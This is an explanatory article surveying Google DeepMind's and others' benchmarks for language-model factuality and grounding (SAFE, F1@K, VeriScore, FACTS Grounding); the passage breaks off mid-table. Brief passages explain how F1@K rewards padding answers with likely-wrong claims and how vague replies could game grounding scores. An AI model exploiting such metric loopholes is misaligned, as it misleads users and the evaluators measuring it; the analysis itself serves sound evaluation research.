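# Google DeepMind's research on factuality and grounding in language models

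## What do factuality and grounding mean for a language model?

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which token (a word or word fragment) is likely to come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are language models trained further to answer requests. They write fluently about almost anything, but some of it is false. *Factuality* is whether what a model states is true, judged against the world or a given source. *Grounding* is whether a given source, such as a contract the user has pasted in, supports every claim in an answer, whether or not the source is right. A *hallucination* is a claim stated as fact that is false or that the given source does not support.

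Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory that builds Gemini, has worked with other parts of Google to develop tests for factuality and grounding. The errors these tests detect come from how language models learn.

### Why fluent text can be false

In pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, developers adjust its internal numbers (its weights) so that it gives a high probability to each next token in a huge body of text. The model learns a great deal about the world this way, but the objective doesn't refer to truth, and Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* that it favors text that is merely plausible. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had already noticed the same problem in programs that summarize news. Developers train these programs to raise the probability of a reference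 summary word by word, and a summary that contradicts its article can still be quite probable by that measure.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and telling it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. All three answers have the form of a birthday, which a model can learn from other people's birthdays, but it can't learn Kalai's date that way.

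Kalai and colleagues argue that a language model trained on error-free text would still generate errors. Their argument uses the model to classify plausible sentences, half of them true and half false, by labeling a sentence "valid" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The rate at which the model generates errors must be at least roughly twice this classifier's error rate, with correction terms that are small when false alternatives far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities are reasonably calibrated. Birthdays are hard for any classifier because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern connects the person to the date.

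The argument gives a minimum hallucination rate for arbitrary facts of this kind. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect a freshly pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The proof is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version published in *Nature*. It relies on the Good–Turing estimator, which uses the share of items that appear only once in a sample to estimate how likely the next item is to be one that the sample lacks.

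This result applies to pretrained models that do answer. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, so later training could in principle teach a model to hold back. Kalai and colleagues blame much of later training's failure to do this on tests that give no credit for declining to answer.

The prediction about rare facts fits what people have measured. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write short biographies and checked them against Wikipedia. The share of supported statements fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure, though those percentages are for the ChatGPT of 2023 and are long out of date. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) adds that a false continuation can also become more probable than the correct one when the training text expresses the correct fact inconsistently.

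### True of the world, or faithful to the document

Jacovi and colleagues divide factuality into being right about the world, from memory or with a search engine, and staying within material that the user supplies. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) keeps this division.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. A model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked when the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers Tokyo, 2021, which is false after the Paris Games of 2024. The model had no document to consult, only its *parametric knowledge*, meaning what it can recall from its weights. In the other example, a model is given a document in which the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars and is asked where they took place according to the document. The grounded answer is "Mars", even though it is false. "Paris, France" is true but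 fails as an answer because it contradicts the document.

Maynez and colleagues studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, including a report on Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary correctly put the election in 2016, although the year was not in the article. The same summary called the candidate "Zac Goldwin", a Conservative MP who does not exist, so it contained both a true addition and a false one within about a dozen words.

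Whether the "2016" is a fault depends on what the summary is for. Maynez and colleagues would accept it, because they think a summarizer may add background knowledge if the additions are true and improve the summary. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) that Jacovi and colleagues built, requires the model to use only the document. The 2020 data support the stricter rule, at least for the small models of that time. Trained annotators found hallucinated material in more than 70% of the summaries. Most of it was added from outside the article, and over 90% of these additions were wrong, so a reader who couldn't tell good additions from bad ones would have been better off with none. However, under the stricter rule a model loses credit for adding true and useful context.

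The word "hallucination" is used for both cases, and researchers disagree about its definition. Bang and colleagues use it only for output that conflicts with the training data or the input, so they would call the outdated Tokyo answer a factual error but not a hallucination. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026), mainly work from Google Research, counts only confident errors, which excludes a wrong guess that the model marks as a guess. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in their titles at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought hallucination should be separated from expressed uncertainty, but 4 said their own paper had done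 so. If a model has a hallucination rate of 10% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the difference may therefore be due only to how each benchmark defines hallucination.

### The "according to" test

*Attribution* means linking a claim to a source that a reader can check. The standard definition comes from Google Research. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) sets out a test called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Essentially, a sentence passes if a reader would agree with it after adding "according to this source" at the beginning.

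The formal version takes more care, because sentences in a conversation lean on what came before. Suppose a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, hears that it was *Wonderwall Music*, and then asks how old he was at its release. The system replies: "he was 25 years old". For that reply to pass,

- the system must supply a source along with it;
- a reader must be able to tell what it means in the conversation;
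- its meaning, written out in full, must be a statement that stands on its own (here, that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out);
- an ordinary reader must be willing to affirm "according to the source", followed by that full statement.

The source in this example is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's dates (25 February 1943 to 29 November 2001), his role as lead guitarist of the Beatles, and the title and release month (November 1968) of his first solo album. It doesn't state his age at the time, but a reader can work it out by subtraction, which is enough for the age to count as supported by the source.

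Rashkin and colleagues list some inferences as hard cases. In one, a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. A reader can infer that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes only by knowing that these three films make up the trilogy and assuming that all three figures refer to the cinema versions. In their trials, the researchers had five annotators judge each output and took the majority view. Annotators had to say whether they understood the output before they saw the source, because people who can see the source tend to fill in what a vague sentence leaves out.

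Two features of AIS matter for everything Google built later. First, an output fails if any part of it lacks support. Second, AIS doesn't measure whether a claim is true. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left the quality of the source to other measures, so a false claim passes if the system can cite a page that contains it. For example, the claim that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars passes if the cited document says so. Readers can then check the source and decide whether to believe it.

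### Why a long answer is harder to grade

Grading a short answer, such as a year, mostly means comparing it with the correct one. A *long-form answer*, one of several sentences or paragraphs, has no single correct version. The ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues collected averaged about 155 words and contained about 35 separate pieces of information each. Around 40% of the sentences mixed supported statements with unsupported ones, so even judging each sentence as a whole would have been too coarse. Errors also became more frequent toward the end of a biography, so a test made of short questions can miss some of the errors that appear in long answers.

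Their remedy was to split each answer into *claims*, short statements that contain one piece of information each (they call them atomic facts), and to check every claim against a chosen source. The score of an answer *y* with the set of claims *A* is the fraction of claims that the source *C* supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

This assumes that whether the source supports a claim is never a matter of opinion, that the source does not contradict itself, and that all claims matter equally. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting the first two assumptions. The third is harder to accept, because a wrong cause of death then counts no more than a wrong middle name.

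Checking claims by hand is also slow, which makes it expensive. Min and colleagues paid freelancers about $4 per biography and estimated that grading 6,500 biographies would cost $26,000. They instead gave a language model each claim with some passages from Wikipedia and had it judge whether the passages supported the claim. A language model used to grade claims is called a *judge model*. Nearly all of Google's factuality tests now depend on judge models, which can be wrong.

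A made-up example shows what the resulting scores measure. A user supplies the Wikipedia paragraph about George Harrison and asks who he was. The answer contains five claims:

| Claim in the answer | True? | Supported by the paragraph? |
|---|---|---|
| He played lead guitar in the Beatles | yes | yes |
| He came from Liverpool | yes | no |
| His first solo album was *Wonderwall Music* | yes | yes |
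| He was 25 when it came out | yes | yes, by subtraction |
| He died in 2003 | no | no |

*Precision* is the share of stated claims that are correct. The answer's precision is 80% (4 of 5 claims) when checked against real-world facts, but 60% (3 of 5) when checked against the paragraph, because the claim about Liverpool is true but not in the source. The answer fails under the all-or-nothing rule of AIS because the source doesn't support every claim.

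A model can achieve high precision by saying very little. An answer that consists only of the claim about the Beatles has a precision of 100% but tells the user almost nothing. Min and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their score, which measures only precision. *Recall*, the share of wanted claims that the answer states, falls when an answer leaves things out. If a good answer should contain eight facts, and the four true claims are among them, recall is 4 out of 8, or 50%. Someone has to judge how many facts a good answer should contain, because facts about the world don't determine that number.

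The *F1 score* combines the two rates by taking their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 + 0.5} \approx 0.62$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so the one-claim answer, with perfect precision and a recall of 1 in 8, scores only 0.22.

A model can avoid errors on short questions by *hedging*, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Yona and colleagues recommend tracking both accuracy over all questions and accuracy over the questions the model attempted. A model that attempts 60 out of 100 questions and gets 45 right scores 45% on the first measure and 75% on the second. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the two, is about 0.56.

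### Who does the work

FACTS Grounding has authors from four organisations: Google DeepMind; Google Research, the company's wider research division; Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to businesses; and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for machine-learning competitions. Dipanjan Das, Slav Petrov and Gaurav Singh Tomar co-wrote both the AIS paper of 2021 and the FACTS Leaderboard paper of 2025. Kaggle hosts the leaderboard and, according to Cheng and colleagues, runs all the evaluations, with some questions kept private so that developers cannot tune their models to them. Even with private questions, Google writes the test and a company it owns scores both Gemini and its competitors.

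The first of the main works is GopherCite (2022), a DeepMind model that backs its answers with quotations from web pages. SAFE, an automatic fact-checker that looks up each claim in a long answer with Google Search, followed in 2024, and Google DeepMind (2024) launched FACTS Grounding that December. SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short questions that test a model's memory, appeared in 2025. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the FACTS Benchmark Suite, which adds tests of memory, search and images to the document test in FACTS Grounding. Google DeepMind's *Evals* page also lists DeepSearchQA, a set of 900 research tasks that take several steps of searching. In May 2026, Yona and colleagues argued that most of the gains on short factual questions had come from models storing more facts, not from models getting better at distinguishing facts they have stored from facts they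 haven't.

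## How does SAFE check a long answer against the web?

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), the fact-checker that Google DeepMind released in March 2024, splits a long answer into claims. It looks up each claim with Google Search and uses a judge model to determine whether the results support it.

SAFE searches the whole web and rewrites vague claims before checking them. Its forerunner, FActScore (Min and colleagues), checks the claims in a biography only against the Wikipedia page about the person. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a true claim that this method misses. A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, but FActScore counts the claim as unsupported because the fact appears on Wikipedia's page about the film and not on Flaherty's. FActScore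 also checks claims exactly as it extracts them, so if one reads "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", the judge model can't identify the film.

### From two sentences to six ratings

Suppose a user asks a model about the Forth Bridge and it answers: "Thomas Telford designed the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge in Scotland that opened in 1890. It had the longest cantilever span in the world until 1917, when a bridge in Quebec, a mostly French-speaking province, overtook it." SAFE would check this answer in five steps.

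1. A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence and lists the claims in each. As Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, point out, the prompt for this step is the one FActScore uses for biographies, with a short task description in front.
2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with "the Forth Bridge".
3. The model decides whether each claim is relevant to the question, and SAFE drops those that aren't.
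4. For each remaining claim, the model writes a Google query and SAFE runs it. By default this happens five times per claim. SAFE keeps the top three results each time, and only their snippets, the few lines of text that Google shows with a link.
5. The model reads the snippets and rates the claim "supported" or "not supported".

The table shows how this might go for the seven claims in the answer.

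| Claim after splitting | Change in rewriting | Relevant? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Telford designed the Forth Bridge | none | yes | not supported |
| The Forth Bridge is a railway bridge | none | yes | supported |
| The Forth Bridge is in Scotland | none | yes | supported |
| The Forth Bridge opened in 1890 | none | yes | supported |
| It had the longest cantilever span in the world until 1917 | "It" becomes "The Forth Bridge" | yes | supported |
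| A bridge in Quebec overtook it in 1917 | "it" becomes "the Forth Bridge", and the claim now mentions the span | yes | supported |
| Quebec is a mostly French-speaking province | none | no | none |

John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed the bridge, and the snippets would probably name them. But the Telford claim would also be rated "not supported" if the snippets didn't mention a designer, because that rating covers both false claims and claims the search found nothing about. The claim about Quebec is true but isn't counted, so the answer has five supported claims and one unsupported claim, which gives it a precision of 83%.

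Checking even this short answer takes 30 Google searches and about 50 language model calls. When Zhao and colleagues ran SAFE on full-length biographies, one claim at a time, it took 28.7 minutes and cost $0.49 per biography.

### The LongFact questions

SAFE's developers also built LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that GPT-4 (an OpenAI model) wrote on 38 topics. Each topic has prompts about particular objects and prompts about concepts. *FactAlign* (2024), a study of how to train models to be more factual, uses only the object prompts, like SAFE's developers. It follows SAFE's procedure and adds an instruction to every prompt asking for as many details and examples as possible.

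The test is narrower than its 38 topics might suggest. Song and colleagues found that the prompts in six of the topics, including medicine and philosophy, mostly ask who somebody is. Other topics, such as sports, contain only "who", "what" and "can you tell me about" questions. Answers to such questions are full of names and dates, the easiest claims to look up.

*FactAlign* offers some indirect evidence that Wikipedia covers most of what these prompts bring up. To save money, its evaluation replaced Google with a program that retrieves Wikipedia passages. The number of supported claims per answer had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's count, and the number of unsupported claims had a correlation of 0.82. However, a correlation between counts doesn't show that the two versions agreed on individual claims, and longer answers will tend to have more supported claims with either source.

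Performance on LongFact also doesn't carry over to other kinds of question. Song and colleagues scored 16 models with the same method on several sets of prompts. GPT-4o, the best on average, scored 86.7 out of 100 on LongFact, 61.4 on history questions from Reddit and 56.7 on biographies. The ranking of the models changed between sets too.

### How many claims does a reader want?

Because a model can reach high precision by saying little, SAFE's developers added a form of recall. It depends on a number, *K*, that stands for how many supported claims a reader wants. If an answer has *S* supported and *N* unsupported claims, then

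$$P = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right)$$

and F1@K is the F1 score of the two, or 0 if *S* is 0. Recall stops rising once the answer contains *K* supported claims, so further true claims add nothing to it.

Take a short answer with 9 supported claims and 1 unsupported claim, and a long answer with 48 supported and 16 unsupported.

| Answer | Precision | Recall at K = 8 | F1@8 | Recall at K = 48 | F1@48 |
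|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (9 supported, 1 not) | 90% | 100% | 0.95 | 19% | 0.31 |
| Long (48 supported, 16 not) | 75% | 100% | 0.86 | 100% | 0.86 |

The short answer scores higher if the reader wants 8 facts and much lower if the reader wants 48. The two tie at *K* = 11, and the long answer scores higher at every larger value, even though a quarter of its claims lack support.

The formula also rewards guessing. When an answer has fewer than *K* supported claims, the score is 2*S*/(*S* + *N* + *K*). An extra claim adds 1 to the denominator, and it adds 2 to the numerator if it is supported. On average, the extra claim raises the score if its chance of being supported is more than *S*/(*S* + *N* + *K*), which is half the current score. For the short answer at *K* = 48, that threshold is 9/58, or about 16%. A model trained to maximize this score would therefore gain from adding claims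 that are wrong five times out of six. Once the answer has *K* supported claims, an extra claim helps only if it is roughly as reliable as the rest.

So a model's score depends heavily on who sets *K* and how. Song and colleagues set it for each set of prompts to the median number of claims across all the tested models' answers. This gave 32 for LongFact but only 11 for ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims instead, and *FactAlign* fixes *K* at 100. A median is less arbitrary than a fixed number, but it makes a model's score depend on which other models are in the comparison. Adding several wordy models raises *K* and lowers the scores of concise models, even though their answers haven't changed.

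Answer length can have a large effect on the score. In tests by Song and colleagues, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, wrote about 16 sentences per answer and averaged 56.0. The November 2023 version wrote about 9 sentences and averaged 43.5, a drop they attribute to recall. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean the shorter answers were worse for readers, and Song and colleagues call it debatable whether longer answers should always score higher.

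Longer answers contain a higher share of errors. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, and precision fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. For topics other than people, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

To find the cause, Zhao and colleagues tested whether an early error leads to later ones. They made the first sentence of each biography false and had the model continue, but precision in the rest of the biography hardly changed. However, asking for 400 words on a single part of someone's life gave lower precision than asking for 200 words on each of two parts (86.0% against 88.3% for early life and career). They conclude that the model runs out of facts it knows well and starts adding doubtful ones. A high *K* therefore pushes models toward the part of an answer where they are least reliable.

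### Was SAFE "superhuman"?

SAFE's developers compared its ratings with human ratings of about 16,000 claims, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. SAFE and the humans agreed on 72% of them. When the developers examined 100 of the disagreements, they found that SAFE was right in 76. The humans were right in 19, The Decoder reports, which leaves 5 that neither got right. SAFE used GPT-3.5 as its language model and cost $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for the human raters.

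If SAFE and the humans were right every time they agreed, and the 100 re-examined cases were typical, SAFE would have been right on about 93% of all claims and the humans on about 77%. These are upper limits because the developers checked only disagreements, so they would have missed any error that SAFE and the humans shared.

The developers concluded from these results that "LLM agents can achieve superhuman rating performance". Gary Marcus, a researcher who often criticizes exaggerated claims about AI, objected in a Twitter post reproduced by ForkLog. He complained that he couldn't find out much about the human raters, and suspected that "superhuman" meant "better than an underpaid crowd worker" rather than better than a real fact-checker. He compared the claim to calling 1985 chess software superhuman.

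The way the human ratings were collected supports his objection. Song and colleagues note that the developers tested SAFE's accuracy only on FActScore's biographies, and according to Zhao and colleagues, the annotators of those biographies had to use preset Wikipedia pages. An annotator who marked the claim about Taylor Hackford as unsupported by Lanny Flaherty's page would have followed the instructions correctly. SAFE could search the whole web, so this disagreement would have counted as a win for SAFE on re-examination. Nobody has published how many of the 76 wins were of this kind, but at least some of SAFE's advantage probably came from better sources rather than better judgment.

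Zhao and colleagues had three university students, with full access to the internet, rate 786 claims from 18 biographies by three language models. SAFE matched their majority vote on 84.5% of the claims, and FActScore matched it on 70.0%. The best result, 89.3%, came from the researchers' own method, BAFE, which checks Wikipedia first and sends only the claims that fail there to Google, with a single query each. BAFE cost about $0.07 per answer. The comparison calls for some caution because the sample is small and the researchers were testing their own method. Still, 84.5% is probably a better estimate of SAFE's accuracy on biographies than 72%, since these raters could look anywhere for evidence.

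I would not read either comparison as evidence about professional fact-checkers, because neither included any.

### When the search results mislead

SAFE rates claims using search snippets, so it can miss evidence that the snippets leave out. Zhao and colleagues describe a true claim that Antonio Gasalla, an Argentine actor, has appeared in numerous plays. SAFE rated it unsupported, although several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support it. The snippets gave only his birth date and some film and television titles, and some carried Google's note that words from the query, such as "plays", were missing from the page.

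Another true claim was that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. At least three of the five searches returned the same snippet, in which "75 wins & 50 nominations" came right before "Academy Awards, USA". The judge model counted the 50 nominations, which were for awards of all kinds, as Academy Award nominations and rejected the claim.

In both cases SAFE marked a true claim as unsupported. To measure how often unsupported claims have evidence against them, Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims from model answers, using up to ten search results for each. The results supported 55% of the claims. They contradicted only 9 of the other 144, and for nearly all the rest the evidence was missing or incomplete. A low precision score may therefore mean that an answer contains many errors, or just that its claims are hard to look up.

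Reading whole web pages instead of snippets helped little with the inconclusive claims. Song and colleagues read the full pages behind the search results for 15 of them and could settle only one. Two were too vague to check, and further searching on the other 12 turned up only weak evidence against one. In *SAGE*, Badshah and colleagues (2026) instead have the model summarize what it has found and improve its next query, though they tested this on free-form question answering and not on long answers.

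### Claims that nobody needs to check

FActScore and SAFE treat everything in an answer as a checkable claim. This mostly works for biographies, but other answers contain advice, opinions, examples and jokes. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted claims no search can confirm, such as "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV", as well as "3.2 is a number", which doesn't need checking. It also split a remark about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. If only the last claim failed, the remark would still have a precision of 75%.

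SAFE's relevance check should remove some of this clutter. Song and colleagues ran it on five texts with 211 claims, and it removed 11% of them, but 58% of the removed claims were relevant. One gave the construction dates of an Italian castle, in reply to a question partly about especially beautiful castles. The irrelevant ones were tautologies or not claims at all, which the splitting step should not have produced.

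VeriScore, Song and colleagues' alternative, extracts only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state with the necessary details of time and place. The model receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns as it extracts claims. This removes the need for separate rewriting and relevance steps. VeriScore uses the claim itself as its only search query and retrieves up to ten results, including their titles.

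Three annotators compared the claim lists from SAFE and VeriScore for 120 texts of eight kinds. They preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgments, and 19 of those were close calls. The test somewhat favored VeriScore, because Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money and asked the annotators to favor lists with little unverifiable content, which is VeriScore's aim. But the relevance check removes few claims, and the margin is too wide for these choices to explain all of it.

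VeriScore has trouble with claims that can't be made short. One answer stated that Chuck Norris's win at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A search can confirm the win and the reputation separately, but the claim is about the link between them. VeriScore is also expensive to run with commercial models. Scoring 400 GPT-4o answers this way cost $1,038, so Song and colleagues trained smaller open models to do the work. Checking claims one at a time can also take more than 100 seconds per answer, so in *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues trained one small model to extract and check all the claims in a single pass.

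### What gets lost in splitting

A claim can also change meaning when SAFE takes it out of its sentence. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFACT*, give the example of an answer about what would happen to the price of gold if people stopped wanting gold jewelry. SAFE extracted the claim that the price "could drop by 20-50% or more" but left out the condition. The judge model then had to check a general prediction about gold that the answer never made. The same would happen in the Forth Bridge example if the splitting step dropped "until 1917" from the claim about the longest span.

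To find out how common this is, Liu and colleagues had four annotators check 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers to 14 real user prompts. About 12.7% were incomplete. Of these, half had lost a condition and 38% referred to something ambiguous. SAFE also missed an average of 1.24 statements about time or cause per answer, compared with 24.5 that it extracted.

The VeriFact method starts with SAFE's list of claims and adds a repair step. Three language models check for incomplete and missing claims, and a problem counts if any of them flags it. Each model alone agreed rather poorly with the human annotators, but together they caught more than 80% of the problems the annotators had marked. A model then rewrites the incomplete claims and adds the missing ones before the search begins.

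Liu and colleagues tested VeriFact on answers they had chosen because SAFE did badly on them. VeriFact reduced the share of incomplete claims from SAFE's 56.7% to 22.5%. For ordinary answers, the 12.7% is a better estimate of SAFE's share. GPT-4o was one of the three repair models and also judged which claims were still incomplete, which could have favored VeriFact. But a version that used only the other two models reached 26.3%, so the improvement doesn't depend on GPT-4o grading its own work.

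When annotators completed the incomplete claims by hand, 24.9% of those claims got a different rating. Supported claims became much rarer and contradicted ones more common, so the precision SAFE reported for these answers was too high. In ordinary answers, about one claim in eight is incomplete. If a quarter of those also change rating, the problem affects roughly 3% of all claims. This rough estimate suggests that lost context matters less for an average score than for answers with many conditions and comparisons.

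### What the answer leaves out

F1@K counts all supported claims equally, so an answer with *K* true but minor facts gets full recall even if it never addresses the question. Liu and colleagues also object that one *K* for all prompts is too low for complicated questions and too high for simple ones.

The FactRBench benchmark measures recall, the share of a prompt's reference facts that a model's answer contains. It has 1,096 prompts, each with its own list of reference facts. For the 649 prompts from real conversations with chatbots, the list contains every claim that VeriFact rated as supported in answers from four language models. The other 447 prompts are Reddit questions from after January 2024, and their reference facts come from highly rated human answers.

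One question was why English isn't the official language of the United States. A Llama model answered that English is the most widely spoken language but that the country has no official one, which was true at the time. Every claim was correct, so precision was 100%, but the answer didn't explain why, and recall was 33.7%.

Reference lists also have problems. GPT-4o had a recall of 77.1% on the chatbot prompts and 16.5% on the Reddit questions, while its precision only fell from 85.1% to 80.7%. Part of the gap exists because GPT-4o was one of the four models that wrote the reference answers for the chatbot prompts, which inflates its recall there. The Reddit lists combine facts from several people's different answers, and a good answer needn't include every fact. Unlike F1@K, FactRBench can distinguish an answer that misses the point from one that covers it, but its recall figures are only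 useful for comparing models on the same list.

### SAFE on research reports

Search-based AI systems now write long research reports that draw on many scientific papers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAFE and similar programs can check such reports. Their test set has 621 sentences from 15 reports, including 120 sentences in which they had inserted an error.

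SAFE, now using the much stronger GPT-4.1 as its language model, rated 55.9% of the sentences correctly. Excluding the inserted errors, 27% of the sentences were unsupported, so about 59% of the whole set was supported, and a program that rated every sentence "supported" would have beaten SAFE. When SAFE rated a sentence "supported", it was right 76.3% of the time, but it gave that rating to only 40.6% of the supported sentences. VeriScore did slightly worse overall, at 52.5%. Huang and colleagues explain that a single passage rarely confirms a claim in a research report, because the evidence is spread over a whole document. When the snippets don't contain the evidence, these programs tend to rate the claim "unsupported".

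Their own program, DeepFact-Eval, reads the entire report for context and searches for relevant documents. It summarizes each document, then asks follow-up questions about details the summary left out. If it still lacks enough evidence, it searches again. With GPT-4.1 it reached 83.4%. Since SAFE used the same language model, the difference must come from how the two programs search and read.

Two features of the test favor DeepFact-Eval, though. The test checks whole sentences and counts a sentence as unsupported if any part is doubtful, while SAFE was designed for small claims. DeepFact-Eval also helped produce the labels that the test treats as correct. Huang and colleagues had experts with PhD-level training label the sentences, then reconsider whenever an AI checker disagreed and gave its evidence. The experts made the final decisions after reading DeepFact-Eval's arguments.

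The researchers had good reason to use this procedure. They had hidden sentences with known answers among the others, and experts working alone in their own fields judged only 60.8% of these correctly. After three rounds of reviewing the AI checkers' objections, the experts reached 90.9%. They corrected themselves after a correct objection in 22.4% of cases, and a wrong objection misled them in 2.8%. This complicates Marcus's objection to the word "superhuman", because even a real expert with limited time is a weak standard for judging a program on hard material.

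Thorough checking with DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 per sentence, and a report can contain hundreds of claims. Checking related sentences in groups of ten cuts the cost to $0.21 per sentence, but accuracy falls to 76.3%.

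## How does FACTS Grounding test whether an answer stays within its document?

FACTS Grounding supplies a document with every question, so the judge models only have to check the answer against that document. This avoids the searches that miss the evidence, which cause many of SAFE's errors. But its scoring is stricter than SAFE's, because a single ungrounded claim fails the whole answer.

### The examples

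Outside contractors wrote the test's 1,719 examples. Each consists of an instruction to use only the supplied document, the document itself (a text or a set of reviews from the web) and a user's request. Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *FACTS Grounding* (2024), lists 860 public examples and 859 private ones. A model's score is its average over both halves.

In one public example, the instruction is "Answer the question using only the information provided in the context." The document, about 1,100 tokens long, describes a robot that cleans skyscraper windows and its likely effect on the window-washing industry. The user mentions a sister who lives in New York with her dog, then asks how these robots work and what they mean for the people who do the job now. A model might add that window washers could retrain as robot technicians. That sounds sensible, but the answer fails if the document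 doesn't support it. The answer may mention the sister, though, because the user's message also counts as a source.

Medical documents make up 29.0% of the examples, legal ones 22.3%, internet and technology 19.2%, finance 18.1% and retail 11.4%. Over 60% of the requests ask the model to find facts, or to find and summarize them. Others ask it to explain a term, compare concepts or list pros and cons.

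The longest documents have 32,000 tokens, or roughly 20,000 words, but the average is only 2,500 tokens, or about 1,600 words. *MedRiskEval* (2025), a study of medical language models, used 219 medical examples of under 5,000 tokens. The public half should contain about 250 medical examples, so roughly seven in eight of them are below that length. The overall score is therefore a weak measure of how well a model handles very long documents.

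The requests are also less demanding than the term "long-form" suggests. Jacovi and colleagues asked the contractors for requests that need long answers, but two of their published examples are "What did the first circuit conclude?" and "which famous economists are mentioned?" A sentence or two could answer either, although the instruction for the second requires headed sections with exactly three bullet points each.

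### How a judge reaches its verdict

The first version of the test used three judge models: Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts with each judge and, for each judge, kept the one whose verdicts best matched human labels. For Gemini and GPT-4o, the best prompt had the judge label every sentence of the answer. That prompt includes a toy example with a two-sentence document: "Apples are red fruits. Bananas are yellow fruits."

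| Sentence in the answer | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Apples are red. | supported | the document states it |
| Bananas are green. | contradictory | the document gives yellow |
| Bananas are cheaper than apples. | unsupported | the document has no prices |
| Enjoy your fruit! | needs no support | it makes no factual claim |

To label a sentence "supported", the judge must copy out a passage that fully supports it, and it may not use world knowledge unless it is "truly trivial". With Claude's simpler prompt, the judge lists the sentences, marks each one accurate or inaccurate, and then gives a verdict on the whole answer.

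The toy answer would fail even without the green bananas, because the document doesn't support the remark about prices. An answer fails if it contradicts the document or adds claims the document doesn't support.

AIS has the same all-or-nothing rule, but the FACTS Grounding judges' prompt is probably stricter about inference. A judge told to accept only "straightforward, indisputable" evidence might reject George Harrison's age, which passes under AIS.

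Each judge's score is the share of answers it passes, and the model's score is the average of the three. An answer that passes with two of the three judges counts as two thirds of a success, because there is no majority vote. Jacovi and colleagues also combined the six rankings (one per judge for each half of the test) with a Condorcet method, which ranks models by head-to-head comparisons. This produced the same order as the average scores.

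### Grounded but useless

In a made-up example from the paper, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The model replies, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The financial report fully supports this reply, but the reply doesn't give any reasons. If such replies passed, a developer could raise a model's score by training it to be vague.

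FACTS Grounding has a second check, which disqualifies evasive answers. Using another prompt, the same judges list the instructions in the user's request and rank them by importance. They compare the answer with a baseline answer on each instruction and report no issues, minor issues or major issues. In version 1, an answer is disqualified only if all three judges find major issues. A disqualified answer counts as inaccurate, even if it is well grounded.

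For a test with *N* examples, let *G* be 1 when a judge finds an answer grounded and 0 when it doesn't. Let *E* be 0 for a disqualified answer and 1 for any other. The version 1 score is then

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{3N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E_i\,(G_{i1} + G_{i2} + G_{i3})$$

Here is how that would work for four invented answers:

| Answer | Judges who find it grounded | Judges who find major issues | Counts as |
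|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1 |
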